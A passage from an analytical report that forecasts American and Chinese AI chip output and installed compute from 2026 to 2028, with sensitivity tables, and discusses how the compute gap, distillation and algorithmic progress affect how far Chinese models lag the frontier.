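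No published source gives a retirement rate for AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says only that OpenAI's rented chips stay in use for multiple years. The forecast assumes that owners retire chips after about four years, so everything bought through 2023 is gone by the end of 2027, and everything bought through 2024 by the end of 2028. If sales before 2025 grew by a factor of 3.1 a year, as they did in 2025, retirements remove 1.6 million H100e from the American base by the end of 2027 and 4.8 million by the end of 2028. They remove 0.2 million and 0.7 million from the Chinese base by the same dates.

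### Results

The next table shows annual output in millions of H100e. The widest range for each ratio comes from pairing one side's low case with the other's high case.

| Annual output | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-designed, low | 29 | 51 | 91 |
| American-designed, middle | 34 | 71 | 148 |
| American-designed, high | 40 | 100 | 250 |
| Chinese-designed, low | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
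| Chinese-designed, middle | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Chinese-designed, high | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Ratio, middle cases | 24 | 39 | 67 |
| Ratio, widest range | 16–36 | 16–77 | 17–167 |

In the middle case, the ratio of American to Chinese annual output almost triples in two years. If American output follows the low case and Chinese output the high one, the ratio stays at about 16 or 17 to 1. It would fall only if China beat its high case or American growth fell below its low case.

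The high American case is probably out of reach because a single year's chips, totaling 250 million H100e, would need about 110 gigawatts of site power at Rubin's efficiency.

These are the installed bases at the end of each year, after retirements:

| Installed base, million H100e | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, low | 37 | 74 | 139 |
| United States, middle | 41 | 92 | 200 |
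| United States, high | 45 | 118 | 303 |
| China, low | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| China, middle | 4.6 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| China, high | 6.0 | 11.2 | 18.4 |
| Ratio, middle cases | 9 | 14 | 24 |
| Ratio, widest range | 6–13 | 7–27 | 8–56 |

For example, China's middle case for 2027 is

$$4.6 + 1.8 + 0.3 - 0.2 = 6.5,$$

or the compute at the end of 2026, plus Chinese output, plus smuggled chips, minus retirements. It is close to the 7.0 million that IFP's forecast gives if rented compute stops growing.

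The installed ratio is much lower than the output ratio because Chinese developers also use American-designed chips. It rises in every case, but only from about 6 to 8 at the bottom of the range. Chip retirements raise the middle estimate for 2028 slightly, from 22 to 24, because a larger share of China's compute is old. China would probably keep old chips running for longer, since it has fewer new ones to replace them.

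Other estimates of the current American lead fall on both sides of the middle figure of 9 to 1 for 2026. Epoch's shares of the compute added since 2022 imply a lead of about 7 to 1. ServerNews reports that IFP puts the lead in training compute at about 16 to 1. Rhodium Group projected a lead of 6 to 1 for 2027 if current policies continued, just below the bottom of the range.

### Changing one input at a time

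The table below shows the effect of changing a single input from the middle case. The ratios are for 2028, and the last column shows the change in the installed ratio.

| Change | Output ratio | Installed ratio | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 24 | – |
| Half as much Chinese HBM in 2028 | 99 | 27 | +14% |
| Strict enforcement of the remote-access rule | 67 | 25 | +5% |
| Twice as much Chinese HBM in 2028 | 40 | 19 | −18% |
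| Memory factories expand more slowly | 49 | 19 | −20% |
| China gets 2 million H200s | 67 | 19 | −20% |
| The remote-access rule stops nothing | 67 | 17 | −30% |
| American chips wait six months for power | 67 | 16 | −33% |
| China gets 7.5 million H200s | 67 | 12 | −50% |
| The US is 49 gigawatts short of power | 67 | 11 | −55% |
| Taiwan's output stops at the end of 2026 | near 0 | 4.5 | −81% |

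Only two of the changes widen the installed ratio, both slightly. The middle case already assumes that the United States stops the growth of Chinese rentals and that China buys no H200s, so better enforcement would have little further effect.

**Chinese HBM.** Memory supply has a large effect on the output ratio and a much smaller one on the installed ratio. Chinese developers will still be using foreign chips and older Chinese chips in 2028, so one year's production cannot change the total much. The effect on the installed ratio would grow after 2028 if the extra memory factories kept running.

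**H200 sales.** IFP reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026. Delivering 2 million would raise China's base from 8.5 to 10.5 million H100e. It would also reduce American computing power, because H200s use the same memory as B200s. IFP estimates that if the supply of that memory cannot grow, each exported H200 prevents the production of B200s with 1.7 times its performance. The United States would then lose 3.4 million H100e, less than 2% of its base, so nearly all of the change in the US-China ratio would come from China's gain.

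Selling China 7.5 million H200s, the number McGuire uses, would halve the ratio. Sales that large are unlikely because the January 2026 rule ties exports to American purchases of the same chip.

If the remote-access rule fails completely and Chinese rentals grow by 1.8 million H100e a year, as IFP expected for 2027, China's base reaches 12.1 million at the end of 2028. If enforcement is strict, rentals fall to 0.6 million, and the base drops only to 8.1 million.

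The chips that Chinese tenants can no longer rent will mostly go to other customers. DIGITIMES cut its forecast of Nvidia's 2027 shipments by 500,000, partly because of the rule and partly because of competition from chips like Google's, but noted that demand exceeds supply, so Nvidia can sell the chips elsewhere. If American companies bought all 3.6 million H100e that Chinese tenants would have rented by the end of 2028, the American base would grow by less than 2%.

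If every new chip in the United States sits idle for six months for lack of electricity, about 59% of the chips bought in 2028 would still be idle at the end of the year. The share is more than half because purchases grow during the year. That would leave the United States with about 134 million H100e in use instead of 200 million.

A lasting power shortage could reduce American computing power further. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. At Rubin's efficiency, 49 gigawatts would run 111 million H100e, more than half of the American base. The middle case assumes very fast construction, because the chips America adds in 2027 and 2028 would need about 72 gigawatts, while SemiAnalysis expected the country to have 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all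 kinds at the end of 2026.

The 49-gigawatt result is probably too pessimistic for American companies, because they could install some of the chips abroad. It also assumes that the whole shortfall falls on AI chips. But power could reduce the American total more than any other input that could plausibly change without a war.

If allied factories increase HBM output by a factor of 1.5 between 2026 and 2028, instead of about 2.1, output of American-designed chips reaches 107 million H100e in 2028 instead of 148 million. A delay to one logic factory would matter less, because the new American sites supply only 7–14% of Nvidia's expected growth and TSMC could make up some of the loss in Taiwan.

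**Taiwan.** If Taiwan's output stopped at the end of 2026 and no other factory could finish American chips before 2029, the American stock of computing power would shrink to about 36 million H100e as chips were retired. China would lose its supply of smuggled Nvidia chips but keep making its own, and would reach about 7.9 million. The American lead would be about 4.5 to 1, half the ratio at the end of 2026. This is the only change in the table that takes the ratio below its 2026 level.

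The true figure could be higher or lower. Packaging plants in Arizona and Korea might finish some chips during 2028, and companies that could not buy new chips would keep their old ones running. China's factories might also produce less in a war, since they depend on imported machines that need foreign parts and servicing.

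## Judging what the gap means for AI models

American AI developers have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Researchers estimate that the compute gap alone should put China about 13 months behind, but according to 80,000 Hours, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. In the combined forecast, the American lead in installed compute grows from 9 to 1 in 2026 to 24 to 1 in 2028. How that would affect the models depends on why the lag is now shorter than the compute gap would suggest.

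### Measuring the lag

On Epoch AI's index of model capability, which combines the results of many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The UK's AI Security Institute compared leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed frontier models. It put the lag at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reports.

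The gap looked wider by late November, partly because the testing firm Artificial Analysis had just changed the method behind its index, and Chinese models did worse on the tests it added. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could reach nine months.

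All these estimates date a model by its public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

The published figures also measure how long ago the leader had the follower's current ability. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current ability. The two periods are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. If Chinese progress slowed to half the American pace, a Chinese lab six months behind today would need a year to reach today's American level.

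### Where the 13 months come from

The 13-month figure comes from IFP, whose method ChinaTalk describes. IFP first estimated that the top US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese labs, counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have historically risen with compute, it concluded that this should give the United States a 13-month lead. It then estimated that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. That leaves 6.5 months, close to the measured lag.

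The first step follows the delay formula used earlier for compute, with one change. Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so what has to grow is effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for those improvements. If $R$ is the compute ratio and $g$ is the yearly growth factor of effective compute at the frontier, then

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}.$$

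A ratio of 16 and a lag of 13 months imply that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, which is plausible. By McGuire's count, the largest training runs have grown 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. If that requirement falls threefold a year, effective compute grows 4.2 × 3 = 12.6-fold a year.

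With the same growth rate, other ratios give these lags:

| American compute ÷ Chinese compute | Lag expected from compute alone |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5 months |
| 9 | 10 months |
| 16 | 13 months |
| 24 | 15 months |
| 100 | 22 months |

Raising the compute ratio from 9 to 24 adds less than five months to the expected lag. Each additional month requires multiplying the ratio by a constant factor, so even large changes in chip output move the lag slowly. 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which, based on the table, would cut the ratio from 16 to 4 and the lag from 13 months to 6.5.

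The expected lag of 13 months is uncertain because it depends on the assumed rate of software progress. If that rate is tenfold a year instead of threefold, effective compute grows 42-fold a year and the expected lag drops to about nine months. Distillation would then have to explain only two or three months. If the true lag is also about nine months, because American labs hold models back, distillation would have nothing left to explain.

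IFP's other figures don't fit the formula well either. In August 2026, IFP put the American advantage in compute at about 10 to 1 and the lead in models at about eight months. It said countering distillation could lengthen that lead by roughly seven months, a figure it took from an American industry estimate. That makes 15 months, while the formula gives about 11 for a ratio of 10. So distillation might shorten the lead by anything from almost nothing to seven months, and 6.5 months is near the top of that range.

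A more extreme estimate of software progress would remove the puzzle. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the compute needed to match an existing capability may fall 60-fold each year. The formula then gives a lag of six months with no distillation. But commenters think the number is too high. It also measures the compute developers need to catch up by any means, including distillation, so we can't tell from it how much of the catching up comes from copying.

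### What Chinese labs gain by copying

Distillation saves compute in post-training, the stage where American labs now spend most of it. In pre-training, a new model first learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. Post-training then improves the model, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which it tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the ones that work. Most attempts fail, and each one uses compute. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI policy at GovAI, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute will rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%.

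A lab that can query a stronger model gets worked solutions without running the failed attempts itself. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples generated by its most powerful model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

IFP based its estimate partly on DeepSeek's distillation experiments, which probably overstate how well distillation would work for a Chinese lab copying Claude. DeepSeek owned both the teacher and student models and could see all of the teacher's reasoning. A lab copying Claude sees less of its reasoning and is trying to match a frontier model, which is much harder than improving a small one. Even so, the copying is large in scale. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million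 messages from its models in five months.

Some researchers think distillation matters much less. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that training on a stronger model's output is an efficient way to get a model's reasoning started but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a lab with no training pipeline for some skill can gain a lot quickly from distillation, but most distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing data. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, credits Kimi K3's gains to the model's architecture and denies that they came from distillation.

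ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream, because followers gain in other ways too. They can buy the same training datasets months later at a fraction of the price, and read about or steal techniques that already work. ChinaTalk therefore thinks following the Americans is worth a little more than 6.5 months.

American labs are now running a rough test of this. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect mass copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in under 1%. If distillation shortens the lag by 6.5 months and the defences hold, the lag should grow towards 13 months over the next year or so. If the lag stays near seven months, Beren is probably right.

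The result will be hard to interpret because the new limits on renting chips took effect in the same autumn. The defences also have gaps. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. ChinaTalk expects hidden reasoning to protect American labs least in coding, because a model's edits and commands stay visible and a copier can check the code by running it.

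Copying may also limit how far a follower can get. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that Zhang thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to surpass Claude. ByteDance reportedly also wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

### Months of compute delay

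ChinaTalk used a different unit, time, to judge the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad. Its model estimates how much later Chinese companies will reach a given amount of compute than they would have without the rule. If they reach in June the amount they would have had in March, the delay is three months. The model includes rented chips but leaves out clusters of 2,000 chips or fewer, because training a leading AI model takes a large cluster. Leaving those out raises the rented share from a fifth to a third.

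A rough calculation supports the model's rule of thumb, a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028 for every 10 percentage points of renting that the rule actually stops. Stopping a tenth of the rented third removes 3.3% of the compute in large clusters. If that compute grows 40% a year (an assumed rate), China needs

$$\frac{-\ln(1 - 0.033)}{\ln 1.4} \approx 0.10 \text{ years}$$

to make up the loss, or 1.2 months. The slower China's compute grows, the longer the same loss sets it back. About half the spread in ChinaTalk's results comes from uncertainty over how much renting the rule will stop.

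A one-month delay in compute puts models much less than a month behind. In the earlier case of good enforcement, the rule stops 77% of renting, and ChinaTalk's rule of thumb gives a compute delay of eight or nine months. But China would lose only about 26% of its large-cluster compute, which raises the ratio of American to Chinese compute by a factor of 1.35. The lag formula then puts Chinese models about 1.4 months further behind. The model lag is shorter because Chinese labs keep improving their algorithms, and copying other people's, while they wait for chips.

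Individual labs can differ from that average. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November release and might not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later, Lin reports. If Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on rented Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do, according to Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge. Under the lag formula, a lab that lost 90% of its compute would fall about 11 months further behind, but a rival with its own chips could still release China's best model on time.

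One late model is weak evidence of the rule's effect, since existing providers have until February 2027 to get licences and labs miss release dates for many reasons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the crackdown on distillation will probably hurt sooner, because it affects the post-training behind smaller updates. He expects the limits on renting to matter more for the big pre-training runs behind flagship models.

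### Many labs or one project

No single lab trains on a country's whole stock of chips. In its 2025 forecast, the AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. China as a whole had about 15%, so a single Chinese project using all of it would have had about as much as Google. The group concluded that China could catch up, or even take the lead, if it concentrated its compute better than the United States did.

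Pooling would still help China a great deal. According to ChinaTalk's figures, China rents 1.2 million H100e, a third of what it has in large clusters, which implies a total of about 3.6 million. That is three times what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. If the best-equipped Chinese lab has a sixth of the 3.6 million (an invented share), giving it the rest would multiply its compute by six and, by the lag formula, bring it more than eight months closer to the frontier. Good enforcement of the rental rule would set China as a whole back by only 1.4 months.

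In practice the chips are hard to pool because they sit in several countries, belong to competing companies and need different software. The US has also moved further ahead since 2025. According to the Hindustan Times article, each of America's tech giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu together.

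Chinese labs also have to decide how much of their compute to use for customers. In Corvino's April count, running finished models took about 77% of the compute that Chinese AI systems needed, while IFP says leading companies now use more compute to develop new models than to serve the public. This may partly explain why the 16 to 1 ratio for training is higher than the 9 to 1 ratio for all installed compute.

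The trade-off was already visible in 2025. A few days after launching its Kimi K2 model, Moonshot acknowledged users' complaints that it was slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Releasing a model's weights partly solves this problem, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips.

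### Whether a lead in compute compounds

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that compute and algorithms can't be separated. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute, so the side with more chips also improves its algorithms faster. As AI models do more of the research, this effect should get stronger. Anthropic thought that closing the loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

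In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most recent gains in capability have come from algorithmic progress, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier. About 33,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak FP16 speed could do $10^{26}$ operations in three months, and they would make up less than 1% of the compute China has in large clusters.

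So Chinese labs are not short of chips for a final training run of that size. They lack the compute to discover the training recipe, which takes many failed experiments, and to serve the model afterwards. This pattern fits the argument that leads compound, and Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The pattern fits less well with Anthropic's statement in May that most capability gains have historically come from simply using more compute.

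If algorithms matter most, the lag depends heavily on how quickly they spread. Let $c$ be the yearly growth factor of training compute, $a$ that of software progress, and $d$ the number of years before Chinese labs learn what American labs know. Then

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln R + d \ln a}{\ln (c \times a)}.$$

With a compute ratio of 16 and training compute growing 4.2-fold a year, the lag in months is:

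| Software progress per year | Ideas spread at once | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| 10-fold | 9 | 13 | 16 |

Faster software progress shortens the lag, because each month of progress makes up for more compute. But most of that benefit disappears if ideas spread slowly. Critics of the compounding argument in effect assume the left-hand column, while Anthropic assumes the right-hand one.

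The evidence up to mid-2026 favours the critics. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* estimates that each generation of open models has taken half as long to catch up as the one before, because other labs work out what the leader did and copy it. The UK institute's estimate of the lag also shrank between 2025 and 2026, when it should have grown if the American lead had been compounding. But Chinese labs were distilling on a large scale at the time, so this pattern may not last once defences against distillation take effect.

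AI Under Heaven notes that Chinese labs lead in research on making models more efficient, and one example is DeepSeek's method for reducing the memory a model needs. But ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI's Anson Ho, argues there is little reason to expect labs with less compute to find better algorithms faster, and American labs can use whatever Chinese labs publish.

Goujon and colleagues object to judging China by how far its models trail the frontier. They think China is competing to put cheap, near-frontier models into factories, devices and public services, where being six months behind may not matter. The Chinese government's 2025 "AI+" plan sets targets for AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, though Goujon and colleagues call these targets vague and hard to measure.

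Widespread use of AI models also requires chips. The most capable open models have become too large for most users to run themselves. Kimi K3 has to run on advanced cloud chips, almost all of them American, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for it, which is more than Anthropic and OpenAI charge for some versions of their flagship models. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, which leaves them far less money to buy more chips.
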